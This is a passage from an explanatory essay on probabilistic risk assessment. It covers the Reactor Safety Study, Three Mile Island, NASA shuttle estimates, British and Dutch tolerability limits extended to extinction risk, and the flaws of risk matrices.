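A single number hides much of this uncertainty. Suppose the chemical plant's engineers are 90% sure that the diesel fails once in 100 starts, but see a 10% chance that its fuel has gone bad and it fails once in five. The most likely accident frequency is still about one in a million a year, but the average over the two possibilities is nearly three in a million. If the company has fifty plants and buys all its fuel from one supplier, the uncertainty does not average out across them, because either the fuel is good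 everywhere or every plant is about twenty times as likely to have an accident as its managers think.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Bartel describes two decades of failed attempts to calculate the chance of a major accident at a reactor. In 1953 a statistician at Hanford, where the United States made plutonium for weapons, proposed calculating the probability of a disaster from the chain of small malfunctions that would lead to it. Within eight months his company, General Electric, found that it could not get realistic numbers, partly because it had trouble imagining all the paths to failure. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an alarming account of a worst-case accident but gave no usable probability for it. Some of the experts it consulted had refused to estimate one. A contractor hired in the mid-1960s produced estimates that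 ranged from 1 in 100 million a year down to 1 in 10 million billion. At the lower figure, a reactor could run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before it had a major accident. The commission recognised that the estimates handled common causes badly, and it never published the study.

In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska, asked to see that unpublished work. The commission refused but promised a new study, and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. About 60 people spent three years and $4 million on the project. By then Congress had abolished the commission and given its regulatory duties to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400.

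Rasmussen's team modelled two reactors in detail and applied the results to the 100 that the country expected to have by 1980. The event trees for one of the two contained about 130,000 possible accident sequences. Most of them made no physical sense, such as those in which a pump runs without electricity. Removing these left about 650 sequences, and removing those too rare to affect the answer left 78. In 51 of the 78, no more than one safety system had to fail after the initiating event. To estimate how many people would die, the team then used 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather records and census data.

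The study put the frequency of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), with an upper bound of about one in 3,300. This was higher than the one in a million that people in the industry often quoted. But the team found that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant. They estimated that with 100 reactors running, an accident that quickly killed 1,000 people or more would happen once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would kill that many Americans.

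The executive summary plotted these results on graphs beside those for air crashes and dam failures. The graphs counted only deaths soon after an accident. For a reactor accident with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the study also predicted 170 fatal cancers a year for a few decades, which adds up to several thousand deaths. The summary gave the cancer figure in a separate table several pages later.

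### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

After complaints from Congress that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but poorly carried out. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The weak treatment of common causes probably made it too low, but the study also did not account for operators improvising, as they had at Browns Ferry, which made it too high. The reviewers were nevertheless "certain that the error bands are understated", though they could not say by how much. The study's data were thin, some of its statistics were wrong, and it was so hard to follow that outsiders could not check it.

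One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further, doubting in a footnote that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already shown. Other specialists thought the review too harsh on the central estimate. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Science Applications, Inc. argued that the study's mean was most likely twelve times too high. But the firm also found the error bars thirteen times too small, so it agreed with Lewis on the main criticism.

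In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, the commission also said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The accident began when pumps in the secondary cooling system failed. A maintenance error had disabled the backup pumps. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps that they needed.

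Bartel notes that the Reactor Safety Study had not predicted this sequence. It had analysed a different reactor design and contained no scenario in which operators switched off the pumps because they misread a meter. But the study had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which was regulators' main worry before the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding. The study had also predicted that the containment building would usually limit the harm, as it did at Three Mile Island.

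The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says the Three Mile Island accident restored the study's credibility. The accident was a good reason to trust the study's ranking of dangers, but not its estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years, so by that estimate the chance of a melt so soon was about 2%. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still came to rely on the study's method, probabilistic risk assessment. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using the method in all its regulatory work, as far as the data allowed, alongside its older rules.

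### NASA gives up the numbers and takes them back

NASA had tried the method before the nuclear industry did. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recall in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that somebody calculated the chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them home early in the Apollo programme. The answer was unacceptably low (below 5%, by a widely repeated account), so NASA avoided such calculations for two decades. It relied instead on *failure modes and effects analysis*, in which engineers list how each part could fail and what would follow, usually without probabilities. NASA's distrust was understandable, since six of the seven crews that set out to land on the Moon succeeded and all seven came home.

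However, without a calculation, little restrained optimism about the Space Shuttle's safety. In January 1986 *Challenger* broke up on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower. Feynman observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Yet about 1 in 25 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket launches had failed.

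The immediate cause was a common-cause failure. Two rubber rings sealed each joint in the booster rockets, the second as a backup for the first, and the cold that morning had stiffened both.

NASA then returned to PRA. A 1995 assessment put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 145 per flight. The fleet flew 135 times, and two shuttles were lost, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. In 2011 NASA's analysts estimated that the risk had been about 1 in 10 on the early flights and 1 in 90 on the last. The later estimates were far closer to the record than the managers' figure, although two losses are too few to show whether the risk was closer to 1 in 145 or 1 in 50.

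Engineers could also use the assessments to find which parts carried the most risk. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck studied the tiles that protected the space shuttle from the heat of re-entry. They estimated that about 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk, and they identified strikes by loose insulation as an important cause of tile damage. A strike by loose insulation later led to the loss of *Columbia*, although it hit the edge of the wing, which was made of a different material.

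### Near misses as data

Major accidents are too rare to provide much data, but engineers can also learn from more frequent events called *precursors*, which remove some of the safeguards against an accident. To assess a precursor, they mark everything that failed on the event tree and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* adds that the same calculation works for a hidden fault, such as an emergency pump that inspectors find broken.

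Suppose the main cooling at the chemical plant fails and pump A's valve is shut, but pump B works. Pump B had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so the event counts as a thousandth of an explosion. Precursors like this also test the model. On the figures above, the main cooling and exactly one pump should fail together about once in 55,000 plant-years, so an owner of 100 plants should see it about once in 550 years. If it happens twice in a decade, the owner knows the figures are badly wrong before anybody has been hurt.

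In 1982 Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka examined 169 precursors at American reactors between 1969 and 1979. They estimated that severe core damage would occur between 1.7 and 4.5 times in 1,000 reactor-years, at least thirty times the rate in the Reactor Safety Study. The industry objected that this was much too high. A few events, including Three Mile Island and the Browns Ferry fire, accounted for most of the estimate, and plants had since made changes in response. The approach is also inherently limited because it replaces estimates with facts only for the safeguards that failed, and still relies on the model for those that held.

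A precursor is useful only if people share what happened. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, which had the same designer as Three Mile Island, and the operators there also cut off emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they discovered the open valve in about 20 minutes. The operators at Three Mile Island never received a proper warning about the incident.

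### Predictions against the record

Predictions at the lower levels of a fault tree have been fairly accurate when tested. In a letter printed in the Reactor Safety Study, A. E. Green, who ran a British reliability service, reported that his group had found predicted failure rates for about 50 pieces of equipment to be within a factor of four of the observed rates. Rasmussen's team could check its own predictions for only two reactor systems, and both predictions were right to within a factor of about two.

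The study's estimate for core melts is harder to judge. Five large power reactors have had a core melt: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, so the study's rate implies about one melt. If melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be only 0.4%. But a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima by knocking out the reactors' emergency power. Counting those as one accident gives a total of three accidents, and the chance of three or more is 8%. The study also did not cover Chernobyl's Soviet design. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and the chance of two or more is about one in four.

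The record therefore suggests that the study's figure was too low, probably by less than a factor of ten, but does not prove it, because even five melts in 20,000 reactor-years is within the study's upper bound. Experience can settle such a question only slowly. The study estimated one melt per reactor every 20,000 years, so even half a century of operating hundreds of reactors has not provided enough evidence to settle it.

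### Perrow's and Leveson's objections

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that better data would not solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which begins with Three Mile Island, he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. Such systems are *interactively complex*, meaning that small failures combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that one step leads to the next before anyone can intervene. A reactor has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff usually have time to correct a mistake before it spreads. Perrow added that safety devices, such as the relief valve at Three Mile Island, can make matters worse because each one adds new connections.

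Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts replied with examples of what they called high-reliability organisations. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, but they have few serious accidents because their staff train constantly and report mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found so many near misses that he sided with Perrow, although none had led to an accidental detonation.

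Perrow did not provide a way to estimate how often accidents will happen, which is where PRA is strongest. He gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, and an accident that is bound to happen eventually may still happen only once in a million years. Someone choosing between two reactor designs needs to know how often each will fail. But his argument explains why PRA's estimates are likely to be too low. Event trees omit unforeseen interactions, and leaving out a path to an accident can only reduce the calculated frequency.

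Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also objects that PRA is designed to find things that break, while accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. One example she gives is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The most probable explanation is that the legs jolted as they unfolded, the software registered the jolt as a landing, and it shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The sensors and the software both worked as specified. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. In her method, *system-theoretic process analysis*, analysts go through each command that a person or computer can give and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too early. An analyst who asked when it would be dangerous to turn off the emergency pumps would have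 come close to anticipating the accident at Three Mile Island.

Defenders of PRA reply that a fault tree can include "software shuts down the engines too early" as easily as a broken pipe, once somebody has thought of it. They also point out that Leveson's method produces a list of dangers with no frequencies, so it can't show which to fix first. Leveson accepts this but argues that a made-up probability for a software error is worse than none. Engineers can use both methods, since Leveson's questions are better for finding scenarios that involve software and operators, and PRA is better for ranking scenarios for which there are data.

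### What the method depends on

PRA suits a machine with a settled design and parts that have long service records. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded in a review reprinted in the Reactor Safety Study that nobody can accurately predict the reliability of a major new system. It said that confidence in a prediction depends on how much the same or similar systems have been tested or used. PRA also requires analysts to find the important scenarios and shared causes of failure, and they can never prove that they have. Their model has to match how people actually run the plant, including mistakes such as leaving a valve shut. Anyone who adapts the method to AI systems will lack the decades of service records that exist for parts such as pumps.

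Multiplying small probabilities makes sense when failures happen by chance, but not when an attack is deliberate. A saboteur who has studied the fault tree will choose a minimal cut set, a group of failures just sufficient to cause the accident, and bring about every failure in it. Rasmussen's team found no convincing way to estimate the probability of sabotage, so they left it out of the calculation.

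Lewis and colleagues thought the trees were worth drawing even where data were inadequate, as long as analysts stated the limits of their knowledge and nobody pressed them to quantify what they couldn't. At the chemical plant, a fault tree without numbers would still have shown that both pumps depended on one diesel.

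## How is it decided how much risk is acceptable?

The engineers estimated that the chemical plant would have one explosion in a million years. A second diesel generator would make explosions even rarer, but the calculation does not show whether the owner should buy one. To decide how much risk is acceptable, regulators and researchers have looked at the risks people already run, asked people what risks they accept, compared costs with lives saved, and set limits in advance.

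### What people already accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr asked how much risk a society will accept in exchange for a benefit. He thought accident records could show this, because society had already reached acceptable balances between a technology's benefits and its costs by trial, error and correction. Inferring acceptable risk from such records is called *revealed preference*. Kates and Kasperson, in *Comparative risk analysis of technological hazards (a review)* (1983), trace the comparative study of technological risks back to Starr's paper.

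For each activity, Starr estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and the benefit per person in dollars. He drew three tentative conclusions:

- People accept voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, that are about 1,000 times greater than the involuntary risks they accept, such as those of the electricity supply.
- The acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as beneficial can be eight times as dangerous.
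- People seem to use the risk of dying from disease, about one death per million hours of life, as a yardstick for other risks. Car travel had become almost universal in America as its death rate fell to about that level.

Other researchers often cited these figures as if they were laws of behaviour, so Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to the same data. The acceptable risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves crossed, so there was no constant ratio of 1,000 between them. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had no benefit figure for it. Starr also valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, but Otway and Cohen showed that an equally defensible method gave $100. The third-power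 rule also relied on miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the work. When the $2 an hour that a miner would have earned for safe work was subtracted, the relationship between the remaining pay and the risk was a straight line.

Accident records show what risks people put up with, not necessarily what risks they find acceptable, and better data would not solve this problem. People may not have known the danger, or may have had no alternative. Car travel also spread while incomes were rising, so Americans may have started driving because they could afford to. A new technology has no accident record yet.

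### What people say they would accept

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly how much risk they would accept, a method called *expressed preference*. In the 1978 study of League of Women Voters members, participants judged the risk and benefit of each of the thirty activities. They also judged how much safer each would have to be to become acceptable, or how much riskier it could get and still be acceptable.

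The participants thought that most of the current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had already found a balance. They saw little relation between an activity's current risk and its benefits. The level of risk they considered acceptable did rise with the benefits, as Starr would have expected, but whether a risk was voluntary was only one of several things that mattered.

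Asking people at least shows what they think about a hazard that has not yet killed anyone, but the League's members did not have to pay for the safety they wanted.

### Paying for safety

Cost-benefit analysis weighs the price of reducing a risk against the benefit, measured in money. Suppose 100,000 drivers would each pay £10 for a safer road junction that cuts their chance of being killed by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £1 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that £1 million the *value of a statistical life*. They estimate it from surveys and from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, so their estimates have the weaknesses of both earlier methods.

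In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gave a benchmark of about £1 million for the value of preventing one death in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE took the figure from the appraisal of road schemes and said that higher values were appropriate for risks to which people are especially averse. By 2008 the figure was about £1.65 million. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023. Such a large difference between two rich countries suggests that the value depends heavily on the method used to estimate it.

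The figure does not measure what any particular person's life is worth. It also applies only to small changes in risk, since a driver who would pay £10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not agree to certain death for £1 million. The figure is therefore a doubtful guide to a hazard that could kill everyone.

Cost-benefit analysis also sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. Under it, a factory could expose its neighbours to a high chance of death if the profits were large enough. HSE therefore contrasts cost-benefit analysis with an *equity-based* approach, in which everyone has a right to some minimum level of protection whatever it costs. In practice this usually means a numerical limit on the risk to an individual.

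### An objection to acceptable risk

Kaplan and Garrick thought the long debate over acceptable risk had failed because people were asking the wrong question. They argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people choose between options, each with its own costs, benefits and risks. The risk that comes with the best option is acceptable, and the risks of the other options are unacceptable, even if they are smaller.

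A one-in-a-million chance of a drowning on the school's trip to the lake would be unacceptable if a nearby pool offered the same benefits with less danger. Keeping the children in the classroom would be safer than either, but they would not learn to swim.

HSE's advice on land use supports Kaplan and Garrick. HSE generally advises against building new houses near a chemical plant where the residents' risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, but it may tolerate a risk ten times higher for people who already live beside one. The danger to a resident does not depend on when the house was built, but refusing permission for a new estate costs much less than making an old plant safer.

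However, Kaplan and Garrick do not explain whose costs and benefits determine the best option. The owner of a chemical plant and the family across the road may reasonably choose differently, and usually only the owner gets to choose. A limit on individual risk gives the family some protection without requiring anyone to prove that the plant does more harm than good overall.

### Tolerable, if it is as low as reasonably practicable

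The British framework combines limits with cost-benefit analysis. HSE first set it out for nuclear power stations, after a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, and later extended it to other hazards. It divides risks into three regions:

| Region | Yearly risk of death to an individual | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must become safer or stop, except in unusual circumstances |
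| Tolerable | Between that limit and 1 in a million | The owner must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more |

A risk is "tolerable" if people will put up with it for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity, even if they are not content with it. They do so on the understanding that somebody is controlling the risk and will keep looking for ways to reduce it.

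The legal meaning of *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) goes back to a 1949 case about the death of a miner. The owner must take a precaution unless its cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the reduction in risk, so a precaution that costs slightly more than its benefits are worth is still compulsory. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, mentions a suggestion that the cost might have to reach up to ten times the benefit before an owner could refuse. The multiple would be highest for risks near the unacceptable region.

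Suppose an explosion at the chemical plant would kill 50 people and a second diesel would cost £100,000. If the plant exploded once in a million years, the diesel would prevent about 0.002 deaths over 40 years. At £1.65 million per death, that is worth £3,300, or £33,000 with the multiple of ten, so the owner could refuse. If the plant exploded once in 10,000 years, the diesel would prevent 0.2 deaths, worth £330,000 even before multiplying by ten, and the owner would have to buy it. But HSE starts by requiring owners to follow established good practice, whatever the risk estimate. If similar plants normally have two diesels, the owner has to install the second one even if the risk is low.

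The upper limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 for British construction workers and 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and related work, both far below the limit. HSE describes its figures as guidelines to be used with common sense. Industry uses them widely, and Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise both the figures and their use in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

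### Limits on large accidents

Limits on individual risk are the same whether an accident would kill one person or a whole town. The residents below the old dam each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of drowning in any year, which is exactly the British limit for the public. That chance would be the same if the dam stood above a single cottage.

Regulators account for the number of deaths with an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the measure of damage. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a tenfold increase. A regulator draws a limit line, and a site fails if any part of its curve lies above it.

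HSE published only one point for such a line. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where people lived beside large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. The later guidance for inspectors assumed that HSE's point lay on a line with a slope of −1, which means that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer:

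F(N) = 0.01/N

In the 1980s the Dutch government adopted a stricter line for *group risk*, its term for the risk of many deaths in one accident at a hazardous site. It begins at ten deaths and has a slope of −2:

F(N) = 0.001/N²

An accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Dutch law later treated this limit as a guide, which local authorities could exceed if they justified doing so.

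| Deaths, N | British line | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The dam shows why the line matters as well as the point. Its F-N curve is flat at 1 in 10,000 a year, which is below the limit for 50 deaths. But the curve crosses the British line at 100 deaths, and at 10,000 deaths it is a hundred times above the line. HSE warned that its criterion might not be valid for burst dams.

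In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals relative to the risks people already face. For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was then about 1 in 2,000, so the first goal is about 1 in 2 million a year. The goals are aims for the regulator, not legal limits on each plant.

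The American goals don't include an F-N line, but we can work out what they imply for one. If 2,000 people live within a mile of a plant, the first goal allows 0.001 expected prompt deaths among them each year. That could be one death every 1,000 years or 1,000 deaths every million years. These points lie on a line with a slope of −1, which stops at 2,000 deaths because nobody else lives within the mile.

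### What the slope means

On a line with a slope of −1, multiplying deaths by frequency always gives the same expected loss, 0.01 deaths a year in the British case. Regulators who choose this slope treat a death in a large accident as no worse than a death in a small one. On the Dutch line, the allowed expected loss falls as accidents get bigger. A death in an accident that kills 1,000 people effectively counts a hundred times as much as a death in one that kills ten.

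One reason to be more averse to large accidents is that they can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community that would have recovered from the same number of deaths spread over many years. But money spent on preventing one accident with 1,000 deaths might have prevented many more deaths in smaller accidents. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, asks whether officials overreact to rare but conspicuous disasters, and notes that most premature deaths do not happen in disasters.

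The decision analyst Ralph Keeney pointed out in 1980 that the fairer option can even be the one that risks a larger accident. Suppose we must choose between the certain death of one of two workers and a coin toss that decides whether both die or neither does. The expected number of deaths is one in each case. Many people would think the coin toss fairer because it gives both workers the same chance, even though it could kill them both.

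In its guidance for inspectors, HSE eventually moved away from built-in aversion to large accidents, citing research that cast doubt on it, and preferred to measure risk by expected deaths. That seems the better default, because analysts can count the extra harm of a disaster, such as a ruined town, directly as a consequence instead of choosing a steeper line to represent it.

### Eight billion deaths

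Extending the lines to the present population of the world gives these limits for human extinction:

British: 0.01/(8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹² per year

Dutch: 0.001/(8 × 10⁹)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year

The British limit for human extinction is about 1.3 in a trillion a year, or one extinction in 800 billion years, which is nearly sixty times the age of the universe. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. If such an impact killed everyone, the risk from these asteroids would be about 8,000 times the British limit. The Dutch limit is 80 billion times lower than the British one.

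Limits on individual risk give very different answers. If a hazard would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying from it equals the chance of extinction. Under the British limit for the public, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year would be just tolerable. That is about 1% per century, or 800,000 expected deaths a year. The American goal of 1 in 2 million would allow 4,000 expected deaths a year.

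Of the F-N lines, the British one gives the strongest support for the view that regulators' own standards require the risk of extinction to be almost zero, because its rule is simple. A site may cause no more than 0.01 expected deaths a year from accidents of a given size, and there is no obvious reason to relax this limit for the largest accidents. HSE also says that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

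But nobody designed these lines for extinction. HSE limited its criterion to major industrial installations, and its inspectors apparently stopped the line at about 1,000 deaths. Their guidance gives the expected loss at the limit as 75,000, presumably in millionths of a death a year, and adding up the frequencies along the British line gives almost exactly that figure if the line stops at 1,000. The British and Dutch limits for extinction differ mostly because the lines have different slopes, which officials chose with chemical sites in mind. At ten deaths, the two limits differ by a factor of only 100.

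Kaplan and Garrick's objection applies here too. The British point is the risk ministers would tolerate for the benefits of one industrial area, but a technology that could endanger the whole world might also benefit all of it. If it were worth as much as a million such areas, the same ratio of risk to benefit would allow an extinction risk of 1.3 in a million a year instead of 1.3 in a trillion. A government also cannot refuse every risk of extinction, because doing nothing leaves some risk too, although HSE's remark about extreme consequences might suggest otherwise.

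The extrapolated figures are therefore useless as limits. Comparing them with individual limits is more informative, because it shows that a standard that looks strict for one person can be very lax when everyone would die together. Any limit on extinction risk, whether from an engineered virus or an AI system, has to account for how many people are exposed. Someone would also have to weigh the particular danger against its benefits, as ministers answerable to Parliament did for the country in the Canvey Island decision, but no institution has the authority to do this for the whole world.

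## How does a risk matrix work, and how well does it rank risks?

These limits apply to estimated frequencies, which most organisations never calculate. They use a risk matrix instead, a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other. Someone decides which two bands a risk belongs in, and the colour or score of the cell where they meet gives its priority. The method doesn't require a fault tree, and a committee can assess twenty risks in an afternoon.

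### A military grid

The matrix comes from the US military's safety standards for its contractors. McAllister and Turner trace the series in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*. The first version, in 1969, sorted hazards by severity alone. The second, the US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), added levels of probability and defined risk as "an expression of possible loss in terms of hazard severity and hazard probability", but it did not combine the two in a grid. The grid first appeared in an appendix to *MIL-STD-882B* (1984), with five frequencies, from "frequent" to "improbable", and four severities, from "catastrophic" to "negligible". The habit of sorting things into low, medium and high is much older, and Moseman (2024) suggests in *Retrospective on the risk matrix, part 1* that it may even be innate.

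The 1993 version attached example probabilities to the words. "Occasional" and "probable" each covered a tenfold range, but "remote" ran from one in a million to one in a thousand. McAllister, of the US Air Force, and Turner, of the defence contractor Raytheon, explain that a committee chose the numbers and had too few levels to make each one a tenfold step. One in a million came from people who worked with munitions and thought it unattainably small. The 1993 standard also did not specify whether the probabilities applied to one item or a whole fleet, which could change the probability a thousandfold for a fleet of a thousand aircraft.

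Civilian organisations later took up the matrix. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, listed terrorism, road building and climate change among the areas where it was used, and noted that hardly anyone had checked whether it improved decisions.

### Three risks in a library

Suppose the trustees of a town library adopt the 5×5 matrix below. The likelihood bands come from Britain's National Risk Register, as given in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021). The money bands are invented. Each band gets a rank from 1 to 5, and a cell's score is the product of its two ranks. Scores up to 4 are green, 5 to 12 are yellow, and higher scores are red.

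| Chance in a year | Under £1,000 (1) | £1,000–£5,000 (2) | £5,000–£25,000 (3) | £25,000–£125,000 (4) | Over £125,000 (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 25% (5) | 5 yellow | 10 yellow | 15 red | 20 red | 25 red |
| 5–25% (4) | 4 green | 8 yellow | 12 yellow | 16 red | 20 red |
| 1–5% (3) | 3 green | 6 yellow | 9 yellow | 12 yellow | 15 red |
| 0.2–1% (2) | 2 green | 4 green | 6 yellow | 8 yellow | 10 yellow |
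| Under 0.2% (1) | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 yellow |

The trustees are worried about thieves, an old water pipe and fire:

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of laptops | 30% | £6,000 | 5 × 3 = 15, red | £1,800 |
| Burst pipe | 20% | £20,000 | 4 × 3 = 12, yellow | £4,000 |
| Fire that destroys the building | 0.15% | £4 million | 1 × 5 = 5, yellow | £6,000 |

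The scores rank the three risks in the opposite order to their expected losses. We chose the numbers to produce this reversal, but none would be unusual for a public building. Kaplan and Garrick insisted that expected loss is not the whole of risk, but anyone who gives extra weight to large losses would worry about the fire even more than its expected loss alone would justify.

The matrix treats every risk in a band alike, even though the theft is only just inside its two bands and the pipe is near the top of both of its bands. The fire's severity band has no upper limit, so a £4 million fire scores the same as a £130,000 one.

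Multiplying the ranks also distorts the ranking. The ranks are *ordinal*, meaning that they give an order but not the distances between levels, like school grades. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would multiply "high" by "moderate", but people will multiply 3 by 2 once the words have numbers. In the library's matrix, each step up the scale is roughly a fivefold increase. A 0.1% chance of losing £250,000 and a 2% chance of losing £12,500 both have an expected loss of £250, but their scores are 5 and 9. Adding the ranks would give 6 in both cases. Multiplying them gives risks in the middle of the grid higher scores than rare disasters with the same expected loss.

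Krisper retells an example of Cox's in which the military matrix produces a similar error. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band of the 1993 standard. An ounce of fuel is negligible but ten pounds is at least marginal, so the weekly spill gets the higher rating, even though the first leak loses more fuel overall, at 52.5 pounds a week.

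### Cox's three requirements

Cox asked what a matrix would need in order to agree, at least roughly, with risk calculated as probability multiplied by severity. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post from 2009, goes through his argument. He proposed three requirements:

- **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
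- **Betweenness.** A slight increase in both probability and severity cannot take a risk straight from green to red. It has to pass through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring.** Risks of equal size have the same colour. No grid can achieve this completely, because lines of equal risk are curves and the edges of cells are straight. Cox therefore applied it only to red and green, and let yellow cover the rest.

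These rule out most ways of colouring a grid, even though they sound undemanding. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one. If a green cell lay directly below a red one, a risk in the top right corner of the green cell would be larger than a risk in the bottom left corner of the red cell. The bottom row can't contain any red either, since every cell there includes risks with a probability of almost zero. Nor can the left column, where severity can be almost zero.

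If a matrix meets all three requirements, its left column and bottom row must be entirely green, and the second column from the left and second row from the bottom can't contain any red. A three-colour 3×3 matrix then has only one permitted colouring, with green along the left and bottom, red in the top right cell, and yellow in the other three cells. A 4×4 matrix also has only one, with a block of four red cells in the top right corner.

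The library's matrix meets the first two requirements. The smallest possible expected loss in a red cell is £1,250 and the largest in a green cell is £250. But it fails the third, because the top left cell is yellow even though nothing in it can cost more than £1,000 a year on average. Meeting the first requirement, weak consistency, did not prevent the trustees' mistake, because it guarantees nothing about yellow cells and two of their three risks were yellow.

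That explains why a matrix can reliably rank so few pairs of risks. Suppose risks are spread evenly over the permitted 3×3 grid, which has five green cells, three yellow and one red. Two risks picked at random have the same colour 43% of the time, so the colours do not rank them. In another 44% of cases, only one is yellow, and the ranking may be wrong. In the remaining 12%, one is red and the other green, which is the only combination that guarantees the right order. Cox's own figure for typical matrices is under 10%.

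The theorem assumes that severity has a maximum and that risk is the product of the two axes. But an organisation that fears disasters out of proportion to their expected loss could reasonably colour the bottom right cell yellow or even red, because of a preference that Cox's formula leaves out. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that the colours are meant to express preferences. He adds a fourth question to Kaplan and Garrick's three, which is how the decision-maker feels about the outcomes, and he considers the colours meaningless if somebody else chose them. That is too strong, since a borrowed matrix can still separate a paper cut from an explosion. The library's trustees probably copied their grid from another organisation, though, so its colours reflect someone else's judgement of how much to fear losing the building.

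### Worse than a coin toss

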